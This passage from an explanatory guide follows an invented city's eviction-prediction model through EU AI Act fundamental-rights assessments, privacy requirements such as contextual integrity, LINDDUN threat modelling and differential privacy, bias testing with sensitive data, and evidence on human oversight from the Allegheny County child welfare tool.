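| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal responsibilities and complaints | Who corrects an error, who answers a complaint and who can stop the model |

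Item (c) is probably the most useful line in the Act for affected non-users. It covers anyone the use is likely to affect, whether or not they operate the system or appear in its data. A deployer that writes only "tenants" has arguably not answered it, because the item requires the groups affected in the specific context. The team can draw most of the answer from the methods for finding stakeholders and its existing table of groups and circumstances.

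Item (d) requires the deployer to take account of what the provider has disclosed about the system. If the provider reports only that 30% of flags are correct, the city can't tell which families the model tends to miss. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so listing the harms is not enough. But Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must give up the system.

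A city could fill in item (e) by copying the provider's manual, so the team should add the names of the caseworkers and the hours they will have for the task. Item (f) is difficult because complaint procedures suit people who know that something has happened to them, such as a wrongly flagged tenant who has had an unwelcome call. A family the system missed has had no call and may see nothing to complain about. The contacts the team thought of reserving for people who ask for help would belong under this item, as a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone detecting the mistake.

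The city must send the results to its market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, but does not need the regulator's approval. As a public body, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. It must update the assessment when it considers that any of the six items has changed. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. That saves work, but an assessment from a city with plenty of empty flats would understate the harm to a missed family in a city that has none.

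### The dates and the draft template

The duties on high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not change the six items of Article 27.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. If the city launched its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design, it would not have to comply until 2 August 2030, the final date for systems that public authorities use. By then the model would have been ranking tenants for well over two years. The delay depends on when the first copy of a type and model came into use, so another city that bought an unchanged copy in 2028 would seem to get the same delay. Anyone writing requirements for a system that will launch before December 2027 should ask for the assessment anyway, since the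 harm to tenants does not depend on the launch date.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a draft notice on who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's. The Commission's AI Office wrote the questionnaire with input from the EU's rights agency. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will be able to fill in the final version online.

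The Commission is also looking for deployers, balanced across sectors, sizes and countries, to test the draft on their own systems. These tests will show whether an official can complete the form. To check the quality of the answers, the Commission would also need to show some completed forms to the people they describe.

### Other assessments, and who has a say in them

The invented city cannot wait until 2027 to carry out an assessment, because EU data protection law already requires one. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the organisation must consult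 the data protection authority before the processing starts.

Article 35 also requires the organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Europe's data protection authorities have advised organisations that decide against this to record their reasons. The qualification gives organisations wide discretion, but a city about to score 20,000 households would struggle to justify consulting none of them. The requirement does not cover people missing from the data, such as an unrecorded lodger.

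The two assessments overlap, and the amended Article 27 lets a deployer refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them. This is sensible for a description of the data, but if the team also copies the list of affected people, a lodger missing from the first assessment will be missing from both.

Other methods are voluntary or apply elsewhere. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for ranking harms by scale, scope and remediability. Its users analyse the context, engage stakeholders, assess risks and impacts, and plan how to reduce them. It gives affected people the clearest role of any method here, though no organisation has to use it.

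The Dutch IAMA, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry, guides a discussion among people with different jobs. They discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and technique it would use, and how staff would act on the output. Then they examine each right the algorithm might infringe, including whether a less intrusive means would be enough. This makes it easier to conclude that the organisation should not build the system, a conclusion that has no obvious place in the six items of Article 27.

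ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations of any kind non-binding guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society and how to document the result.

The United States and Canada both require impact assessments for some AI systems, but their rules bind federal bodies, not cities. US agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is the main basis for a decision on benefits, an agency must test the system, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and offer people a way to appeal, though officials can grant waivers. Canadian departments must fill in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate decisions, and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require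 stricter safeguards.

| Assessment | Who must use it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies in the EU | Nobody |
| Data protection (GDPR, Article 35) | Organisations whose use of personal data is high-risk | The data protection officer; people in the data or their representatives, where appropriate |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Affected people, to a depth that depends on the risk |
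| IAMA | No general legal duty | A mixed team; citizens' panels and interest groups are suggested members |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Nobody; advises involving interested parties |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Canadian federal departments | Legal advisers, and expert reviewers at higher levels; the form asks about other stakeholders |

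As a qualification to the first row, the Act's preamble encourages public bodies to involve others in the assessment. The law firm Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* lists these as representatives of groups the system is likely to affect, independent experts and civil society organisations. A preamble helps people interpret a law but creates no duty. None of the binding rules in the table gives affected people an unconditional right to a hearing.

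### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives researchers applying for EU funding a way to show which risks in an assessment are serious. The research team rates the risk to each affected right separately on a four-level scale and never averages the levels across rights. The method is expert advice, not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed it to fit the AI Act and had already proposed elements of a template for Article 27 in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

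The invented city shows why the second rule matters. Suppose the team numbers the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). It rates the risk to physical safety at 4, because the model's list could lead a violent man to his former partner. It rates privacy at 2, and discrimination and access to a remedy at 1 each. The average is 2, which sounds manageable. Adding four more rights that the model hardly affects, each rated 1, would lower the average to 1.5 without making anyone safer.

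Without averaging, the rating for physical safety stays at 4 until the team addresses that risk. Here the team would hide former partners' contact details from caseworkers, which it has already set as a hard limit, and then rate physical safety again. Better protection against discrimination could not lower the 4. This seems right, because the model's fair treatment of other tenants does not help the woman whose address leaks.

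The Canadian questionnaire instead adds up points from all the answers, then deducts 15% from the total if the department scores at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a whole system needs, as the Canadian levels are meant to do, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the system treats each person acceptably.

Averaging can also distort the rating of a single right. The risk to physical safety is tiny when rated across 20,000 households, because only a few former partners are in danger. The team should therefore rate each right separately for each group on its list. Choosing a level still takes judgement, and two careful teams could disagree about whether a risk is high or very high. Having affected people present when the team chooses the level would at least expose the disagreement.

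### Whether the assessments work

There is no direct evidence yet on Article 27, because no deployer has had to comply with it. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries for *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), and the report's foreword asserts that assessing rights leads to better-performing technology. This is plausible, since a team that asks whom a model misses will also find some of its errors, but interviews can't establish it. Establishing it would require comparing similar systems with and without an assessment, or at least checking how many later complaints concerned harms the deployer had listed under item (d).

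Indirect evidence suggests that an organisation's own account of its risks tends to be incomplete. The company filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined often left out the type of risk behind an incident. The Homesound engineer's first answers to Ulrich's questions changed a great deal once the researchers spoke to outsiders. A form that an official fills in alone will probably be incomplete too.

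The complaint that the rules are too burdensome has had the most effect on the law. The amending regulation's preamble describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Those are good reasons for delay, but they have little to do with the length of Article 27. A team that has already found the affected people and written down the likely harms could perhaps complete the article's six items in a few days. The burden is much heavier for a small town that buys several systems and employs nobody who has done this before, though a template and cross-references should help. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, has welcomed simpler rules, but not at the expense of fundamental rights.

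Critics on the other side expect the assessments to become mere paperwork. The Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) objects to the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for meaningful public consultation on the template, and the Commission has at least opened the draft to comment. The concern about paperwork seems the more serious of the two criticisms, because a city could describe its tenants without speaking to any of them, list grave harms, notify the regulator and launch the model unchanged, all without clearly breaking any part of Article 27.

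Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. An equality body that received complaints from disabled tenants could compare the complaints with what the city had written. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase process for going beyond the form.

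The invented city could also improve its own assessment with little extra work by recording, beside each risk, who told the team about it and which requirement changed as a result. If the first entry is always "project team" and the second is usually blank, the head of housing should not approve the launch.

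## Specifying privacy for people who did not choose the system

An impact assessment might record that the invented city's model could reveal where a former partner lives. The system needs privacy requirements to prevent this. The most familiar one is to ask people for permission first, but that does little to protect most of the people in the city's records.

### Why consent is a weak basis

Consent protects people who understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing much. A tenant behind on her rent may feel she can't refuse a request from the housing office. The GDPR's preamble advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. If the tenant does refuse, she could miss out on a call from a caseworker, because the model can't flag a household it doesn't score. The files also include neighbours, children and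 former partners, and nobody asks for their consent.

AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the notes, show how consent works in practice. Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* reports that Australia's regulator of health practitioners has said doctors can decline to see patients who don't agree to a scribe. Researchers on the University of Melbourne's *Who’s Asking?* project cite early reports that patients get little information and are reluctant to voice concerns. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff do not need to ask for explicit consent before using a scribe, though they may judge one unsuitable for a highly sensitive conversation. Not asking avoids presenting a forced choice as a free one, but other rules then have to protect the patient.

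People still want to be asked. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were when the conversation was about domestic abuse. People preferred doctors to seek consent, and some felt that using a scribe without telling them was a breach of trust. The city already has to tell tenants about the model, and it should also let them refuse scoring. Those who refuse could still get help through the 100 contacts the team considered reserving. But the other privacy requirements must also protect a tenant who agreed only because she felt she had to.

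### Who sends what about whom

In the poll, people's comfort with the same tool depended on what they would be talking about. Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech set out in 2004, explains why. In this theory, information moves within social settings, such as healthcare or education, that have their own purposes and norms, and privacy means that the flow fits those norms.

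To describe an information flow, the team names the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). Consent is one such condition, and others include notice and authorisation (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, 2025).

Suppose a tenant in the invented city reports a damp bedroom and mentions that it makes her daughter's asthma worse. Later, the model's builders want to use old repair reports.

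| Element | The tenant's report | Reuse for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Tenant | Repairs team |
| Recipient | Repairs team | The model's builders |
| Subject | The tenant's daughter | The tenant's daughter |
| Type of information | A damp bedroom; asthma | A damp bedroom; asthma |
| Transmission principle | The office uses it to make the repair | The office reuses it to predict evictions, without telling anyone |

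According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), changing even one element creates a different flow that needs its own justification. Here, three have changed. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems with memory, adds that lawful access to information does not settle whether moving it to another setting is legitimate. It recommends that systems store the original conditions with the data and enforce them.

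The city's existing rule would not prevent this reuse. It forbids combining rent arrears with medical records, but a repair report is not a medical record. *Position* (2025), a critique of how AI researchers apply the theory, warns against protecting only certain types of information and says all five elements must be stated. A fuller requirement would be: "After telling all tenants, the repairs team may give the model's builders the date of a tenant's repair request and whether the repair is finished. It may not pass on the text of the request."

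Engelmann and Nissenbaum consider a norm legitimate if it supports the purposes of its setting. Repair reporting exists to keep homes fit to live in, and it stops working if tenants don't report damp because they fear being scored. The city could reply that preventing evictions is also a purpose of a housing office, so both uses belong to the same setting. The theory does not settle this, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some information flows have no established norm. In the sessions it already plans, the team can ask tenants which reuses of their data would surprise them.

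AI can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. For example, a supplier might offer to predict domestic abuse from noise complaints, broken doors and late rent. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many such predictions use whatever data is convenient, even if it has little to do with what the developers claim to measure. A high accuracy score on the developers' own test data does not make the data more relevant. Engelmann and Nissenbaum therefore reject some people's conclusion that AI can infer "everything from everything" and that rules about types of data are pointless. The city should forbid the prediction of domestic abuse from such data, because a correct guess would put a dangerous fact on file and a wrong one could cast suspicion on an innocent person.

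### Looking for threats with LINDDUN

Contextual integrity helps the team judge a flow that somebody has already noticed. To find flows systematically, the team can draw a data flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists its four elements: processes that transform data, stores that hold it, external entities such as people, and the flows that connect them. Part of the city's diagram, written as a list, would be:

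1. Tenancy files (store) → model (process): rent payments and household details
2. Model (process) → flag list (store): the 1,000 flags
3. Flag list (store) → letter program (process): names and addresses
4. Letter program (process) → whoever opens the letter (external entity): the letter
5. Letter program (process) → contact log (store): the date and type of letter

An engineer would naturally write "tenant" in the fourth line, and would then probably miss the most dangerous flow in the system.

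The team next checks each flow against LINDDUN, a widely used framework named for the initials of seven types of privacy threat. NIST's *Question 2*, part of US government guidance on genetic data, shows how this works for a clerk who hands a biological sample to a laboratory technician. The analysts keep one threat, linking, because the technician may be known for work on a particular disease, which would connect the sample to that disease. They rule out the other six and give a reason for each. They also describe practical attacks on the whole system and keep only those that match a threat they found.

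Privacy threat modelling can produce a long list of threats. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) analysed a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as remaining holiday. Three researchers found 127 threats, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. A housing team with that many threats could rank them by severity and remediability, as it already does for other harms. LINDDUN covers only harms that involve personal data, so it would not lead the team to consider the 300 households that the model misses.

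### A letter that the wrong person opens

Suppose a flagged tenant doesn't answer the phone, so the city writes to her: "You may lose your home because of unpaid rent. Call us for confidential help." Her abusive partner opens the letter. He may have been taking her wages and telling her that he pays the rent, or she may have been saving money to leave him. Either way, he now knows the office wants to speak to her privately, and he may punish her or stop her from calling.

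This situation is probably more common among flagged households than among others. The US housing department, HUD, tells landlords of subsidised housing that domestic abuse can directly cause missed rent. An abuser may injure the victim, sabotage her job or force her to hand over her earnings. A model that flags households for unpaid rent will therefore tend to flag victims, even if no one intends it.

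The table applies Liao and colleagues' definitions of the seven threat types to the letter.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting pieces of data to learn more about someone | He connects the arrears with money she said she had spent on rent |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | No added threat; he already knows who lives there |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to someone | "Thank you for your call" would leave her unable to deny asking for help |
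| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | If only flagged households get this letter, the envelope alone reveals the flag |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much | The letter mentions debt, though its only purpose is to get her to call |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Telling people too little or giving them too little control | She doesn't know that the letter is coming and can't stop it |
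| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The city must tell tenants about the model, but doing so here would reveal the flag |

In 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), reprimanded Charnwood Borough Council for sending a letter to a victim of domestic abuse at the address she used to share with her ex-partner. He opened it and read her new address. According to Forbes Solicitors' *ICO enforcement against Charnwood Borough Council for data breach*, an online change of address had not gone through, and the council was writing to tell her to update her address. No AI was involved, but a program that sends letters automatically could repeat the mistake many times before anyone noticed.

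The invented city's team could derive these requirements:

- **Channel.** Caseworkers phone first and write only after two failed calls. Tenants, who can already choose how the office contacts them, can name a safe channel such as a work phone or the advice charity, without giving a reason or proof. A change of address or channel must reach every program that sends letters before the next letter goes out.
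- **Wording.** The letter asks the tenant to call about the yearly tenancy check. It does not mention rent, eviction, earlier calls or the model, and it never repeats contact details. Every household gets the same letter once a year, and a flag only brings the date forward. A separate notice tells all 20,000 households about the model and explains that it can affect these dates.
- **Logging.** The contact log records when the office called or wrote and which standard letter it used, but not why a tenant chose a safe channel. The log does not appear in tenants' online accounts, because an abuser may know the password.
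- **Access.** Only the caseworker handling a household and the manager who assigns cases can open its flag. Receptionists see the safe channel and nothing else. The system records who opens each flag, and somebody outside the team looks for staff who open flags without a reason.

The ICO recommends putting alerts on files when staff need to be especially careful. The safe channel does this without revealing to every receptionist that a tenant is a victim. HUD similarly allows landlords to accept a tenant's spoken statement about abuse without documents.

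These requirements have drawbacks. A bland letter is easier to ignore, so some tenants who would have responded to a blunt warning may lose their homes. Yearly letters to 20,000 households will also bring in calls that ten caseworkers have little time to answer. Comparing the two wordings on real households would endanger some people, so it would be safer to ask the advice charity to find survivors of abuse willing to comment on drafts. Court papers must state the claim, but the caseworker can try the safe channel before the papers arrive.

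The hardest problem arises when a woman's abusive partner is also a joint tenant. The arrears are his too, and he can ask the city for the data it holds about him. The safe channel is information about her alone, so the office should store it under her name, apart from the household's record. The city's lawyers should determine before launch whether he is entitled to see the flag.

### People who appear in someone else's data

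A child protection file describes parents, grandparents and sometimes neighbours, and some of them may be dangerous to others in the same file. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner names and shames two councils in warning about data breaches* describes how Wakefield's council sent a father court documents containing the home address of the mother and her two children. The mother was afraid of him because of past violence. An AI tool that summarises such files could copy an address into a summary meant for somebody else. The system should therefore record whose address each one is and who must not receive it, and a named member of staff should check each document before it leaves the office.

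Sensors in a home also record visitors. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to voice devices in older adults' homes, notes that connected devices can create information flows that users don't know about. Visitors probably know even less. On a project like Homesound, a resident might accept microphones for his safety, but his agreement doesn't cover a friend who talks about her divorce over coffee. The sensors could also show how long a home-care worker stays, which her employer might use to judge her work. Possible requirements are that the device recognises sounds itself and never stores or sends speech, that anyone in the room can see when it is on and pause it, and that nobody uses its data to assess care staff.

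Social workers' AI transcription tools raise the same problem on a larger scale. Dozens of English local authorities are piloting them to record, transcribe and summarise care assessments, according to Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026). If a woman mentions her brother's drinking during an assessment, a social worker taking notes by hand might leave it out. The tool records every word, and the brother doesn't know about the conversation.

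The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published the most detailed recent study in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) says AI transcription tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. The institute found the current approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", with risks such as bias and invented content not fully assessed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

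The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a passage from the study that is especially relevant to absent relatives. According to the passage, social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ significantly on how reliable they are, and the tools create new ways to misrepresent people's experiences in official records. The interviewees were all staff, so the study can't show how often people would dispute the records about them.

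For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026), Meers and colleagues instead surveyed 1,127 members of the public in England, all of them carers. They compared attitudes to automated and manual notes, and to systems with and without human review. They sorted these attitudes into four types, from "enthusiasts" to the "resistant". However, a social worker who reviews a summary can only check whether it matches what the woman said about her brother, not whether what she said was true.

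For the people discussed, a city could require that:

- the summary leaves out anyone whose details make no difference to the assessment
- it attributes claims about absent people to the speaker, as in "Ms A says that her brother drinks"
- the social worker can stop the recording at once if someone mentions abuse
- the city deletes the audio once the social worker has approved the notes, unless somebody disputes them
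- the supplier may not use the audio or transcript for anything else.

### A controlled language for monitoring people

Requirements like these are easy to write vaguely. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) offers a controlled language, a restricted form of English, for systems that continuously monitor people through devices. It has 87 permitted verbs and a fixed sentence structure. The engineer may begin with a condition, must state what the system shall do, and must end with a list of the stakeholders whom the monitoring may affect or who need to discuss it. A requirement for a home sensor might read: "When the sensor detects a fall, the System shall alert the Carer about 'a possible fall'. Relevant stakeholders: Resident, Carer, Visitor, Home-Care Worker."

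Each stakeholder then chooses a value that matters to them from a psychological map of 56 human values, on which opposing values lie far apart. A program converts the distance between two people's values into a conflict score from 0 to 1. In the main example, a factory tracks workers' locations in dangerous areas. A worker who chooses freedom and a manager who chooses authority get a score of 0.55, which is in the top quarter of the scores that pairs of values can produce. The manager and a product owner concerned with workers' health get about 0.27. Pfister and colleagues intend the score to show which disagreements to discuss first. They stress that people may still be in conflict when their score is low, and that a requirement may still be acceptable when the score is high.

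To build the language, they examined 1,596 requirements from five public collections and found 117 that involved monitoring people. They used 92 of these to develop the grammar and 25 to test it. Of a further 84 requirements from other collections, the language fully expressed 66, partly expressed 15 and could not express three. They report that it captured 96.4% of the 84, but this includes the partly expressed requirements, and it fully expressed only 78.6%.

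Some of the compromises matter for privacy. The language could not express "during the night", so an engineer could not properly limit a bedroom sensor to certain hours. Pfister and colleagues plan to add this. They also tried to express 20 requirements for a drone system and fully expressed 13. A language model had written most of the 20, and experts had checked those.

Seventeen researchers and engineers then tried the language and looked at the scoring tool. Sixteen thought the tool could be useful, but several had trouble writing correct requirements. Pfister and colleagues also interviewed one expert. These first impressions are encouraging, but nobody who had to live or work under monitoring evaluated the method, and the tests don't show whether it helps teams find privacy problems.

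The required stakeholder list is the most useful feature here, because the engineer has to consider who else the device will record. The engineer can still leave out visitors, though, and a visitor is unlikely to attend the workshop where people choose their values. The basic sentence structure also has no required place for who receives the data or how long they keep it. A team could add both, along with the other elements of contextual integrity.

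### Collecting sensitive data to find discrimination

The simplest way to protect a sensitive fact is not to collect it, but if the invented city doesn't know which tenants are disabled, it can't tell whether the model works worse for them. Suppose 60 of the 600 households that will lose their home include a disabled tenant. If the model finds 18 of those 60 (30%) and 282 of the other 540 (52%), the overall figure is 50%, which doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

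Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, allows organisations to use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data here means the GDPR's "special categories", which include health, ethnic origin and religion. The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amended version extends it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities had advised in January 2026 that such use should stay strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards.

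An organisation that relies on the article must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures include replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
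- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

On a plain reading, the city could not give its supplier a list of disabled tenants. It would have to get the flags from the supplier and do the comparison itself. The article expressly creates no duty for deployers to test for bias, so a city could cite privacy as a reason never to test. The team should therefore write its own requirement to do so.

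To measure the share of endangered disabled households the model misses, the city needs disability data only for households that lost their home. For a past year with the same figures, that means asking about 600 households instead of 20,000. A random sample of 2,000 households would be worse, since it would include only about six of the 60 disabled households that lost their home. Comparing wrong flags would take similar data on the 1,000 flagged households. Some evicted families will be hard to find, and others won't want to answer, so the city should report how many it reached.

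The special categories don't include poverty or experience of domestic abuse. The city could apply the same conditions to this data anyway, since a leak could do just as much harm.

### When privacy protection hides errors

Protecting privacy when publishing the results can also hide the model's errors for small groups. Suppose eight of the 60 disabled households include a deaf tenant, and the model finds only one of the eight. Many organisations withhold counts below a threshold such as ten, because neighbours might recognise the people behind a small number. If the city did the same, its published table would show that the model misses 70% of disabled households, but not that it misses seven of the eight with a deaf tenant. If the table gave the total and every other row, a reader could work out the missing number by subtraction. The city would then have to withhold a second row, which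 would hide the errors for another group.

Differential privacy instead adds random noise to published results. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits how much including or removing any one household can change the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε. For a single count, a standard form of noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If ε is 0.2, the factor is about 1.22 and the standard deviation is about seven households. The city could add this noise to the number of households the model found and publish the group sizes exactly.

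| Group | Will lose their home | Found by the model | Typical error in the published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 600 | 300 (50%) | About 1 percentage point |
| With a disabled tenant | 60 | 18 (30%) | About 12 points |
| With a deaf tenant | 8 | 1 (13%) | About 88 points |

The same noise barely affects the overall figure but makes the figure for deaf tenants useless. A reader might still take that figure as evidence that the model works well for deaf tenants.

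Noise can also make the model worse for small groups. Some methods of private training limit the influence of each record and add noise at every step. The model will usually still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of households, but it may not learn one that appears in only eight. If it then missed the one deaf household it used to find, its overall recall would fall only from 50% to 49.8%. The team should therefore compare results for each group with and without noise in the training. It should wait to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy until it settles its other conflicts.

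A small audit team, working under the conditions of Article 4a, should see exact counts, while the city should use suppression or noise in the figures it publishes. The audit team can combine several years of results and read the seven missed files to look for a common cause. If a group is too small to report on safely, the city must say so in the public version and may not describe the result as "no difference found".

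## Specifying human oversight that can work

The city's audit team may find that the model misses seven of the eight households with a deaf tenant, but the finding helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Organisations often specify human oversight in one line, such as "a human makes the final decision". This leaves out who the person is, what they can see, how long they have, and what happens to people whose cases never reach them.

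### Three separate jobs

Oversight involves at least three jobs, and each can catch errors that the others tend to miss.

| Job | Who does it in the invented city | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing single cases | A caseworker | Arrears that the tenant paid last week | Households without a flag |
| Supervising the whole system | A senior official outside the casework team | A group of tenants the model often misses | One household's unusual circumstances |
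| Hearing challenges | An official who took no part in the original decision | A wrong record; a family that needs help and has no flag | People who don't know about the model or are afraid to complain |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for problems across many cases and has the system changed. It adds compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts, but none of the three layers is meant for handling challenges from affected people.

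One person can do more than one of these jobs, but each job needs a named person. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found two people formally responsible for oversight and a risk that each would leave it to the other. Clear roles matter even more when review has more stages, as in Amsterdam's three-step human check for its welfare model.

### What the law requires

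Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do: know what the system can and can't do, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and shut the system down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

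*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads Article 14 as requiring that a person can override the system, but not that a person is present. On that reading, a city could comply without anyone looking at most of the system's flags. The article's wording on automation bias is also hard to put into practice, because a provider can't ensure through design that a caseworker is aware of the bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that wording into questions for designers, including whether the screen offers several alternatives instead of one prediction, whether more than one person reviews each case, and whether reviewers know what over-reliance could do to the people affected. The Article 14 duties don't apply until December 2027, so the city should write them into its contract with the supplier in the meantime.

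Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

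Article 22 may apply even though a caseworker handles every flag. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, treats a decision as in effect automated if staff accept the output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper does not offer a formal legal interpretation.

The argument is weaker still for the 19,000 households without a flag, since no caseworker looks at them. Lawyers could dispute whether leaving a household off a list counts as a "decision", but the effect on a family about to lose its home is significant. *AllotNet* (2026), on allocating humanitarian aid, proposes that a system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. This rule is sensible as long as someone eventually reviews everyone in the queue. The city's queue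 stops at 1,000 households, so those beyond that point are in effect rejected.

### Early evidence from child protection

Some of the best evidence on whether people can correct a model comes from a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there reports possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the calculations, so workers had been seeing some wrong scores.

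*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

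De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They wonder whether newer workers would do as well. The study also tested a fairly easy kind of correction, because the tool had the wrong data and workers could see the right data. In the invented city, by contrast, many of the 700 wrong flags may come from correct records, since many tenants with serious arrears keep their homes.

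Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). If the county had followed the scores automatically, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

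This is good evidence against automating the decision, but it doesn't show that workers using the tool were fairer than workers without it. The gap was 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so workers seem mainly to have prevented the tool from widening it. The automatic rule would also have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated, which may account for some of the difference. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

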